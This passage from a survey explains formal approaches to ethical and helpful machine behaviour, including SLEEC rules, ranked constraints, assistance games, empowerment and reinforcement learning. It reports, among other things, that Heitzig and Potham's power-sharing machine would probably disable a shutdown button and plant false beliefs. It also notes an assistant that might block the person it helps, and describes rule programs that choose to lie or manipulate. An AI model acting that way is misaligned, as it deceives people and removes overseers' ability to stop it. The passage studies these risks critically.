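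A user can gain an advantage without lying about their condition. Someone who gives 5 to their own conditions and 1 to everything else will rarely have to give way. Another person with the same conditions would only tie, which isn't enough to win. If the selfish user already has the robot, they benefit from a failed negotiation, because they keep the robot under first come, first served. Honest users who value their privacy are worse off. They may withhold a condition, but the robot then leaves it out of their claim.

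### Rules with exceptions

These robots negotiate only over choices that the law leaves open. Their designers assume that the robots already obey the law and that an emergency can override a negotiation, but don't explain how a robot would check either. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) treat law and safety requirements as fixed limits within which a system should keep negotiating people's preferences as it runs. A machine needs some way to represent these limits, such as a set of written rules.

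Researchers have developed a format for this called SLEEC rules, which stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The standard example is about a care robot:

If the user asks for the curtains to be open, the machine opens them. If the user is undressed, it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate such rules into classical logic, so that a program can work out what a robot must do. They first had to settle what "unless" means. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that Ana misses the meeting if she is in Rome. But we could add that she may attend remotely from Rome without contradicting ourselves. The sentence therefore covers only the case in which Ana isn't in Rome, and "in which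 case" adds the other half:

A unless B, in which case C = (¬B → A) ∧ (B → C)

Here ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Applying this definition twice turns the curtain rule into

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

The first three letters stand for facts the robot senses: the user asks (a), is dressed (d), and is highly distressed (h). The others stand for obligations to open the curtains (o), not to open them (n), and to say why (s). The arrow is the same plain if-then under which everyone who had never met a person in need counted as helpful. It causes no problem here, because a rule about what to do when somebody asks should have no effect when nobody asks.

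In plain logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, so each rule has to contain its own exceptions. The order of these exceptions can have unexpected effects. Suppose the experts add a third exception at the end, "unless there is a fire, in which case open the curtains". Under the general translation, a later exception applies only if all the earlier ones do. If the user is undressed but calm, the second exception doesn't apply, so the third doesn't either, and the robot keeps the curtains closed during the fire. The experts could avoid this by writing a separate rule for fires, but that rule might conflict with this one.

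Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) turn SLEEC rules into working robot code in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*. They write a separate version of the robot's behaviour for each exception, and the robot switches on at most one version per rule. They describe the active exception as the last one whose condition holds, so the robot would open the curtains in the fire. But their formula also requires the earlier exceptions' conditions to hold, so the robot would keep the curtains closed. The description and the formula agree in many ordinary cases, which makes the difference easy to miss.

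Missing information causes another problem. If the user is undressed and the robot can't tell whether they are distressed, then in classical logic the rule implies neither that the robot should open the curtains nor that it should refuse. Troquard and colleagues also write the rule in Prolog, a programming language that treats anything it can't prove as false. In that version, the user counts as calm and the robot refuses. The robot would also treat a user as undressed whenever it had no record that they were dressed.

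Working out what follows from a set of rules can be slow. Troquard and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of rules. A robot may also have to do the work on a small onboard computer. In *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots' Decision Making Using Datalog*, Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard investigate faster methods for such devices.

### Ranking what can go wrong

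A list of exceptions covers only what somebody thought of in advance. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an alternative for unmanned aircraft. The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If it has no suitable plan, or its plan isn't working, it gets new ones from a separate planning program. The program labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the aircraft picks the least bad plan.

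In one example, an aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. Another aircraft, with people on board, is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the right. The concerns have ranks from 1 to 4, where 4 is the worst to violate:

| Plan | Risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to itself, hitting the lights | 1, 2 |
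| Turn right | damage to itself, hitting a person | 1, 3 |
| Go straight on | hitting the manned aircraft | 4 |

The aircraft compares the most serious concern that each plan violates, and considers less serious ones only to break ties. It therefore turns left, although going straight would violate fewer concerns. Under this method, any number of broken lights is better than one injured person, which would not be true if the aircraft added up the violations.

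The ranking does not account for how likely or severe each violation is. If turning left were impossible, the unmanned aircraft would turn right towards the person on the ground, even if the manned aircraft were almost clear of the runway. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree.

Such a method is attractive because it is simple enough for a program to check exhaustively. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) show in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that they can formally verify that a system chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. The guarantee doesn't cover false beliefs or good plans that the planner failed to suggest.

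It doesn't cover a bad ranking either. The program listing for the brake example prints the ranks in reverse, so damage to the aircraft itself is a 4 and hitting the manned aircraft is a 1. This is presumably a slip, because the aircraft reportedly turned left. But an aircraft with those ranks would go straight on and hit the manned aircraft, and it would still pass a check that it follows its ranking.

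### Limits above every priority

A ranking on its own never rules anything out, since a low-ranked action still wins if the alternatives are worse. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, therefore add hard constraints. They want formal rules to play a part in an AI system's development from the beginning, and they demonstrate the idea with a short program that chooses between actions. Each rule in the program has a priority, and designers can also mark a rule as hard. Their illustrative rules include:

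| Rule | Priority |
|---|---|
| Protect life | 100 |
| Avoid serious harm | 90 |
| Don't discriminate | 80, hard |
| Respect autonomy | 70 |
| Don't manipulate | 60 |
| Be truthful | 50 |
| Protect privacy | 40 |

To compare two actions, the program first checks the hard rules. If only one action breaks a hard rule, that action loses. Otherwise the program works down the priorities and counts how many rules each action breaks at each level. At the first level where the counts differ, the action that breaks fewer rules wins.

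Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth endangers a life, and lying breaks only the rule about truthfulness, so the program lies. This exception follows from the priorities, so nobody had to write "lying is allowed when it protects life", as they would in a SLEEC rule. The program can still report that it broke the rule about truthfulness.

The priorities only rank the rules, so breaking a rule with priority 100 isn't equivalent to breaking two with priority 50. This prevents weak claims from adding up to a strong one, but it can be too strict. Each rule is either broken or not, so publishing a whole town's medical records would count as better than letting one person come to serious harm. Drechsler and Plump concede that a fixed order may be too rigid, and suggest thresholds or context-dependent priorities as possible improvements.

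They illustrate hard constraints with a choice between an action that uses a discriminatory criterion and one that causes a minor inconvenience. The program rejects the discriminatory action, but the ordinary priorities would have given the same result, because inconvenience isn't among their rules. The hard constraint makes a difference only when avoiding discrimination conflicts with one of the two higher-priority rules, protecting life and avoiding serious harm. Neither of those is a hard constraint, so this program would endanger a life rather than discriminate.

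How bad this is depends on what counts as discrimination. If putting children first in a lifeboat counts as discrimination by age, the program would refuse to do so even when lives depended on it. The robot in the mall, which gives precedence to people who are old or have a health condition, might break the rule repeatedly. A designer therefore needs to define a hard rule much more carefully than a rule with a priority, because no other consideration can correct a mistake in it.

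In another of their examples, an assistant recommending something to a user can either use misleading emotional pressure or present the facts, make its recommendation and leave the decision to the user. The pressure breaks the rules about autonomy and manipulation, so the program chooses the honest approach. But the program works only with true-or-false labels such as "manipulates a person", and something else has to decide whether a label applies to a particular message. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that if the label is wrong, a formally correct decision can still be a bad one.

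In this example, the rule about manipulation has a priority but isn't a hard rule. Suppose a patient will die without a medicine, and only misleading pressure would get them to take it. Protecting life outranks both autonomy and truthfulness, so the program would manipulate the patient. Some people would agree with that choice, but anyone who thinks a machine should never manipulate people would have to make the rule hard and accept that the patient may die.

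### When every option breaks a rule

Sometimes every available action breaks a limit. One response is to veto them all. Dennis and colleagues describe earlier work on military aircraft that used an "ethical governor" to block any plan it classified as unethical. This works when doing nothing is safe. But an aircraft without brakes keeps moving, so vetoing all three plans would presumably send it straight into the manned aircraft, the worst of the three outcomes. Dennis and colleagues therefore treat ethical concerns as constraints that the aircraft may violate when it has no better option.

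Drechsler and Plump say that their program reports when no admissible action exists. But if both actions break a hard rule, the first step of their printed comparison function doesn't separate them, so the function goes on to compare them by priority. Unless another part of the program catches the problem, the program can then choose an action that breaks a hard rule. The program does report ties, so that a person can decide or a designer can add a rule that separates the two actions.

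With SLEEC rules, the problem appears as a conflict between obligations. One rule might require the robot to open the curtains because of a fire, while another requires it to keep them closed because the user is undressed. Troquard and colleagues' translation into logic represents "must open" and "must not open" as separate letters, o and n, so both can be true without contradiction. The robot then has two obligations but can't meet both.

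If an engineer added a statement that o and n are never both true, the rules and the facts would contradict each other. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the robot would have every obligation at once. It is therefore better for experts to find such conflicts before anyone uses the robot, and Troquard and colleagues mention two existing tools that help with this.

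The problem is milder for the negotiating robots, because serving either person is permissible. If they can't agree, they can fall back on first come, first served, which may not be the fairest rule but is one people are used to.

### Who draws the line

Philosophers, lawyers and experts in the relevant field, such as nursing, develop SLEEC rules together. They start from general principles, compare them with what the robot can do, and revise the rules until no conflicts remain. Casadei and colleagues see it as an advantage that this work is separate from programming, because the experts don't need to know how to code. The user has no obvious part in the process, even though the rules cover things that belong to the user, such as the curtains.

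Dennis and colleagues based their aviation scenarios on conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, and chose a short list of concerns to demonstrate the method. Drechsler and Plump expect institutions to declare their own rules and priorities, so two hospitals could run the same program and get different decisions. But the disagreement would be visible, whereas it is hard to find in a neural network's training data. Drechsler and Plump also suggest a hard rule that only authorised people may change the priorities, though someone would still have to decide who is authorised.

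Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and they don't believe that asking stakeholders for their values can guarantee that a system behaves correctly.

Users have the most influence in the negotiating robots because they choose their own ranks. But the designers choose what there is to rank, and Reichert and colleagues warn that designers may build in their own ethical beliefs without noticing. To address this, they recommend involving ethicists or groups of users. The list for the mall shows why this is needed, because users can't express the view that everyone should wait their turn. The lowest rank is 1, so if someone with this view gives everybody a 1, the robot counts conditions and sends that person to the back whenever someone else has more of them.

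It can also be hard to tell whether something should be fixed or open to negotiation. Autili and colleagues use the example of a drone that monitors the environment. They treat aviation rules as fixed, and the balance between good data, wildlife and the neighbours' privacy as negotiable. But in Europe, data protection law already limits what a drone may record of the neighbours, so part of their privacy should be treated as fixed too. Autili and colleagues criticise designs that settle ethical questions before a system is in use, but somebody still has to decide what is not open to negotiation.

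Separating public limits from private preferences also leaves out private limits. Many people have a few things they won't do under any circumstances, even though the law allows them. A vegetarian, for example, won't eat meat no matter how many other considerations favor it. Memon et al. and Reichert et al. both treat a user's moral preferences as considerations to weigh, never as vetoes. In the mall robot's profiles, the strongest commitment a user can express is a 5, and two 3s are enough to outweigh it.

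## Helpfulness as a quantity to maximise

Designers who accept that one consideration can outweigh another can go further and represent helpfulness as a number. The machine predicts a score for each available action and picks the action with the highest. It doesn't need a record of a similar case, because it can calculate scores for a situation nobody has asked about. But how well it chooses depends on how accurately the score measures helpfulness.

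### Weighing another person's interests

The simplest score adds part of the other person's utility to one's own, where utility is a number for how well things go for someone:

U(action) = u_self(action) + w × u_other(action)

The weight w represents how strongly the agent is disposed to help. At w = 0 the agent ignores the other person, at w = 1 it counts their interests as much as its own, and a negative weight makes it spiteful. *Towards Decision Support in Reciprocation* (2016) notes that models of altruism often use a version in which the weights on the two utilities add up to 1.

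Suppose that helping the post office clerk takes a customer 10 minutes and saves the clerk 25. If leaving scores 0, helping scores −10 + 25w, where w is the weight the customer gives to the clerk's time, so the customer helps if w is above 0.4. A customer with a weight of 0.5 will give up 10 minutes to save the clerk 25, but not to save the clerk 15. Donati and colleagues' records can't represent this sensitivity to the stakes.

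A larger weight on helpfulness makes the disposition more robust, because the customer will help even when helping demands more of them. The weight doesn't represent the disposition's strength, since a customer with a given weight either always helps in a given situation or never does. To represent someone who helps nine times in ten, a designer could make helping gradually more probable as the score for helping rises.

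The weight also has no meaning until both utilities are in the same units. Suppose the customer rates the lost time at −2 and the clerk rates the help at +5, each on a personal scale that goes up to 10. With w = 0.5, helping scores −2 + 2.5 = 0.5, so the customer helps. If the clerk's scale goes up to 1 instead, the clerk rates the same help at +0.5. Helping then scores −2 + 0.25 = −1.75, so the customer leaves, even though the customer's kindness and the clerk's need haven't changed.

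Watching people's choices doesn't solve this problem, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten doesn't change any of their choices. A designer could put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that a fixed range also rules out "utility monsters", people whose utilities are so large that nobody else's interests count. But if 0 is each person's worst outcome and 1 is their best, someone with a mild preference counts as much as someone whose livelihood is at stake.

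Even with the right units, the score doesn't distinguish kindness from ordinary duty. Donati and colleagues suggest that an altruistic action must be good from other people's point of view and must be something they don't take for granted. A clerk who serves a customer meets the first condition but probably not the second.

### Predicting what an action will do

To use a score like this, a robot must first predict the results of its actions. In the 2010s, Alan Winfield and colleagues gave robots a *consequence engine*, a simulation that predicts what each possible action would lead to before the robot acts. In a 2014 experiment by Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, a robot had to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. When two were in danger at once, it sometimes took so long to choose between them that it saved neither.

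*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a model of such an engine and a formal check that the engine protects people from harm when it can. The model ranks individuals first and outcomes second, which is too simple for a home robot that has to weigh privacy against the need to report a problem.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a later version by Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield, based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Every few seconds, the engine predicted the outcome of the robot's current plan. Harm to a person carried the largest penalty, disobedience a smaller one, and damage to the robot the smallest. If the plan would incur a penalty, the engine interrupted it and gave the robot new goals. Nallur warns that a small typing error in the code could reverse these priorities.

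Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, made such a change on purpose. They placed two small humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot played a person who didn't know which was which. The other was an assistant that knew, and it could go to either button, point to either button, or do nothing. About once a second, it predicted where each of these five actions would leave both robots and scored the result for each of them with

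q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the robot's final distance from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and 0.92 at a distance of 0.5. By changing one line of code, Vanderelst and Winfield produced three different assistants:

| Assistant | Score to maximise | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | q of the person | pointed out the right button if the person was heading for the wrong one |
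| Competitive | q of the assistant | went to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | −q of the person | pointed out the wrong button if the person was heading for the right one |

The helpful and aggressive assistants both ignore their own interests and differ only in the sign of the weight they give to the person's interests. Both need to predict what the person will do, so better prediction makes both more effective. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering can't prevent this kind of misuse and that regulation is needed.

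The experiment is simple by today's standards. The "person" was a robot that always followed the assistant's pointing, and the researchers told the assistant which button was right. A machine in a post office would usually have to work out for itself what the person wants.

### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a model of this problem. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share a single score, but only the person knows the goal that the score depends on. According to Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, Fern and colleagues introduced such games in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, under other names. A game consists of

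- the possible states of the environment, s,
- the actions open to the person, a_H, and to the machine, a_R,
- the possible goals, θ, and how probable each one is at the start, and
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive.

The machine learns about the goal by watching the person. After each of the person's actions, it updates its belief b(θ) by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × probability that someone with goal θ would do this

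The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If only one decision remains, the machine should pick the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum over all goals θ of b(θ) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). In a longer game, it also has to consider how its action will affect later rewards.

The machine has no interests of its own to weigh against the person's. It can also assign a probability to each possible description of what the person is trying to do, whereas the logical definition of help requires it to settle on one.

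### When to ask first

Suppose a machine is 70% confident that it knows which kind of help the clerk wants. The right help is worth 1, the wrong help −2, and doing nothing 0. If its confidence is p, acting is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

If the machine's confidence p is 70%, the expected value of acting, 3p − 2, is 0.1, so a machine that couldn't ask would act. Now suppose asking first always reveals the right help, but the delay reduces the value by 0.2, to 0.8. The machine should then ask unless 3p − 2 is more than 0.8, which requires a confidence above about 93%.

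This threshold depends on the stakes. If the wrong help were worth −20, the machine would need to be about 99% confident to act without asking. If the wrong help kept its original value but asking subtracted 0.5 instead of 0.2, 83% would be enough. A fixed threshold can't adapt. The dialogue system Eva has a threshold of 0.6, so it would act at 65% confidence, even though the original values give acting an expected value of −0.05, which is worse than doing nothing.

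Acting first can also be better if mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the clerk can correct the wrong help at a total loss of 0.3, so a wrong first attempt is still worth 0.7. At 70% confidence, acting is now worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, which is better than asking.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this reasoning to assistants built on language models. Their method, REVOIR, works roughly as follows:

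1. A language model proposes several guesses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It drafts possible questions and simulates how a user with each of those intentions would reply.
3. It estimates how good its best action would be after each reply, and subtracts the cost of the question and the reply.
4. It asks only if the result is better than acting now. If the user can correct its actions, it includes what it would learn from a correction in the value of acting.

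In a simulated household, REVOIR had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about 6 percentage points worse than REVOIR, so some of REVOIR's advantage must come from how it used the answers.

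Another test used ambiguous factual questions. Two other methods asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty about what the user meant. With GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, their answers were almost equally accurate, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. A question can reduce uncertainty without being useful. For example, asking the clerk's age would teach a machine something but probably wouldn't change what it does.

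When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied more on corrections, and the total number of questions and corrections fell, whereas it rose with every other method in that comparison. More reasoning time was no substitute for REVOIR, since ordinary assistants asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think these assistants spent the extra effort on improving their answers instead of considering whether to ask.

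Language models played the users in both tests, and real people may give vaguer answers. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with a second one.

### Helping to build an unknown house

REVOIR works with a few guesses at a time, but some tasks have too many possible goals to list. Laidlaw and colleagues studied one such task, in which a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. Both players get +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

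A standard method of learning by trial and error failed because most of the assistant's changes early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own changes made it slightly more active. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The program then uses these predictions to simulate many sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. With a simulated person, the results were:

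| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen real people then built houses under several conditions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks.

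### When the machine misreads the person

To infer a goal from someone's actions, a machine needs a model of how people with different goals behave. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight such models. Two of these, programs that had learned to build as efficiently as possible, finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst when the researchers tested them with the other models. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real people. The data for these models came from recordings of five people over 18 building sessions.

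A wrong model can also leave the person unable to correct the machine. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns to place blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player will add one more. The person wants one of two shapes:

- The *wide* shape needs both new blocks at the side.
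- The *tall* shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 20% in the wide shape, but that is the one the person wants. The person puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people act as if they were building alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly make this move, and someone who wanted the tall shape would make it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to

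(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If the person had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, which also makes the tall shape. So the person can't get the wide shape whatever they do. This happens whenever the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability below one third, however rational it takes the person to be.

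Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot should instead assume people choose their moves with its reaction in mind. If the robot occasionally makes mistakes, someone who wants the tall shape does slightly better to start on top, because the robot is then surer of what is missing. Someone who wants the wide shape has to start at the side. The first move reveals the goal, so the robot can build the right shape whatever it believed at first. They prove that this approach is optimal in games where every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it.

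But this robot can also be wrong about what the person wants. Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape, and nobody thinks about how the robot will react. The first robot always builds the tall shape, so it succeeds 80% of the time. The second gets every wide shape right, but half of the people who want the tall shape start at the side, and it builds them the wide one, so it succeeds only 60% of the time. The second robot still has an advantage, because people can learn to signal to it, while the first would build the tall shape whatever they did.

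### Empowerment

Another approach is to help people without guessing their goals at all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment* in 2005, which is how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the resulting state. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Researchers often leave out the maximum and use the agent's actual behaviour, because this is easier to compute.

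Suppose someone in a corridor can go through any of four doors, each leading to a different room. Their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If someone locks two of the doors, it falls to 1 bit. If every door leads to a random room, their empowerment is 0, because their choice of door doesn't affect where they end up.

A machine that maximises a person's empowerment would unlock doors for them without needing to know which room they want. But the measure counts every room equally, so if it had to choose, the machine would unlock three cupboards instead of the only exit.

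*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often suggest too much, leaving the programmer to find and fix wrong guesses. Writing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the researchers trained an assistant to write that code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

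They took existing programs, cut each one at a random point, and used a language model to estimate how probable the next stretch of code was. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch of n tokens (words or parts of words) for which

−log P(next n tokens | code so far) < η

The threshold η sets how predictable the code must be. At η = 0.32, the whole stretch of code must have a probability of at least about 80%. The method does not need human ratings or infer the programmer's goal. However, it is only loosely connected to empowerment, because unpredictability is an upper limit on how much influence a choice has. For example, a variable name may be hard to predict but have no effect on what the program does.

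In a simulation with another language model as the programmer, the assistant increased the share of problems solved by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on stretches of other lengths. Eighteen people then tried it alongside an untrained version of the same model that could suggest at most 20 tokens:

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
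| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. They accepted fewer of its suggestions in total, about 17 each compared with 21, so they presumably valued having fewer interruptions. For this study, the researchers set η to 4, which allows stretches with a probability as low as 6%, so the assistant was writing much more than the obvious code. The assistant was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and everyone worked on competition-style problems, so the results may not carry over to larger models or everyday programming.

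People can also lose control over their choices in ways that the formula may miss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) presents large-scale evidence that conversations with current AI assistants have a meaningful potential to disempower users, and suggests that optimising for short-term satisfaction may contribute to this. It describes well-supported users as becoming clearer, more confident and better able to act on their values. Someone could have many options and still lack all of these qualities.

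### Bystanders

An assistant that empowers its user can take power away from somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each try to reach their own goals, and the assistant moves boxes to help the user. The researchers trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it.

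They tested both kinds on 400 random layouts, 100 for each set of abilities. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

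None of these assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. In one layout, an assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them didn't help the user.

The largest difference was in the last row. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way, and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere. The comparison may also make this other assistant look better than it is, because a random assistant that can freeze the bystander will presumably sometimes do so, which would lower the standard that the trained assistant has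 to meet.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. Among 106 layouts where the first kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. This is weighted concern again, now for two people other than the machine. Both quantities are measured in bits, but somebody still has to choose the weight, and Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer to whom an assistant should prioritise.

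### Sharing power among many people

Heitzig and Potham propose a score for a machine that affects many people. It is a theory without experiments so far. They start with C, the probability that a person could attain a given goal, reduced if it would take a long time. A person's power is

I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

Someone who is certain to attain whichever of two goals they choose has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone with four possible goals and a 50% chance of attaining whichever they choose has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Squaring C therefore favours a few reliable options over many doubtful ones. Every C is between 0 and 1, so nobody can become a utility monster by having strong preferences. But the result depends on which goals the designers count as different. If they treat a red cup and a blue cup as separate goals, anyone who can choose between them is counted as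 having more power.

The machine then combines everyone's power with

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

The number ξ sets how strongly the score favours people with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, but if one has 3 bits and the other has 1, P is only about 0.68. With ξ = 2, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 lowers P so much that no gain to three others who also started with 1 bit could offset it. A machine using this score would therefore tend not to take away someone's last real choice for other people's convenience.

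Heitzig and Potham also derive how such a machine would probably behave. It would sometimes ask for confirmation because people can give the wrong order by mistake, even though it has no beliefs about what they want. In their example, a person gives the wrong order or the wrong confirmation 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. By their formula, the person's ability to get what they want is 0.891 if the machine obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. The machine would therefore ask once and then obey.

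Some of the other predictions are less welcome. The machine might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain their goals. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would lose its help permanently. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's power as measured by the score. But if the score is wrong, people may need that button, and the machine would still have the same reason to disable it.

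## Training dispositions into a system

A machine that chooses actions by score has to calculate the score whenever it acts. A designer can instead use the score as a reward during training, so that the machine acquires a tendency to act in ways that scored well. In this method, called *reinforcement learning*, the machine tries actions, receives a number after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat those that received high numbers. After training, it no longer needs the score to act.

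### Ethical theories as rewards

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) turns several ethical theories into rewards for simple learning programs, called agents. The agents play games in pairs, and in each round both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

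A selfish agent's reward is simply its own points. The other agents had different rewards. If R_M is the agent's own points and R_O is its partner's, the rewards were:

- *Utilitarian:* R_M + R_O
- *Deontological:* −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0
- *Equality:* 1 − |R_M − R_O| / (R_M + R_O)
- *Kindness:* 5 for cooperating, and otherwise 0
- *Mixed:* half the equality reward plus half the kindness reward, with kindness rescaled to run from 0 to 1

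For one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, these formulas give:

| Agent | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | 0 or −5 | 0 or −5 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Each agent kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward would follow from making move a in state s, where the state was the pair of moves from the previous round. After every round it updated the estimate:

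Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here R is the reward the agent just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is its highest estimate for any move in the new state. γ (0.9) sets how much future rewards count, and α (0.01) sets how far one round can shift the estimate. The agents began by moving at random and gradually switched to the moves with the highest estimates. With four states and two moves, an agent's disposition consisted of eight numbers, so a person could read it almost as easily as one of Donati and colleagues' records.

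The agents played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every pairing 100 times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated, so they did well with one another, but the selfish agent exploited them every time. Most of these results follow from the values in the table. A utilitarian agent, for example, gains one point by cooperating whatever its partner does.

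It is harder to explain why the deontological agent keeps cooperating with partners that defect. Once its partner has defected, both of its moves earn 0, so the formula allows it to defect in return. But all its estimates started at 0, so those two moves stayed tied throughout training. Its continued cooperation presumably comes from how the program broke ties rather than from the ethical theory.

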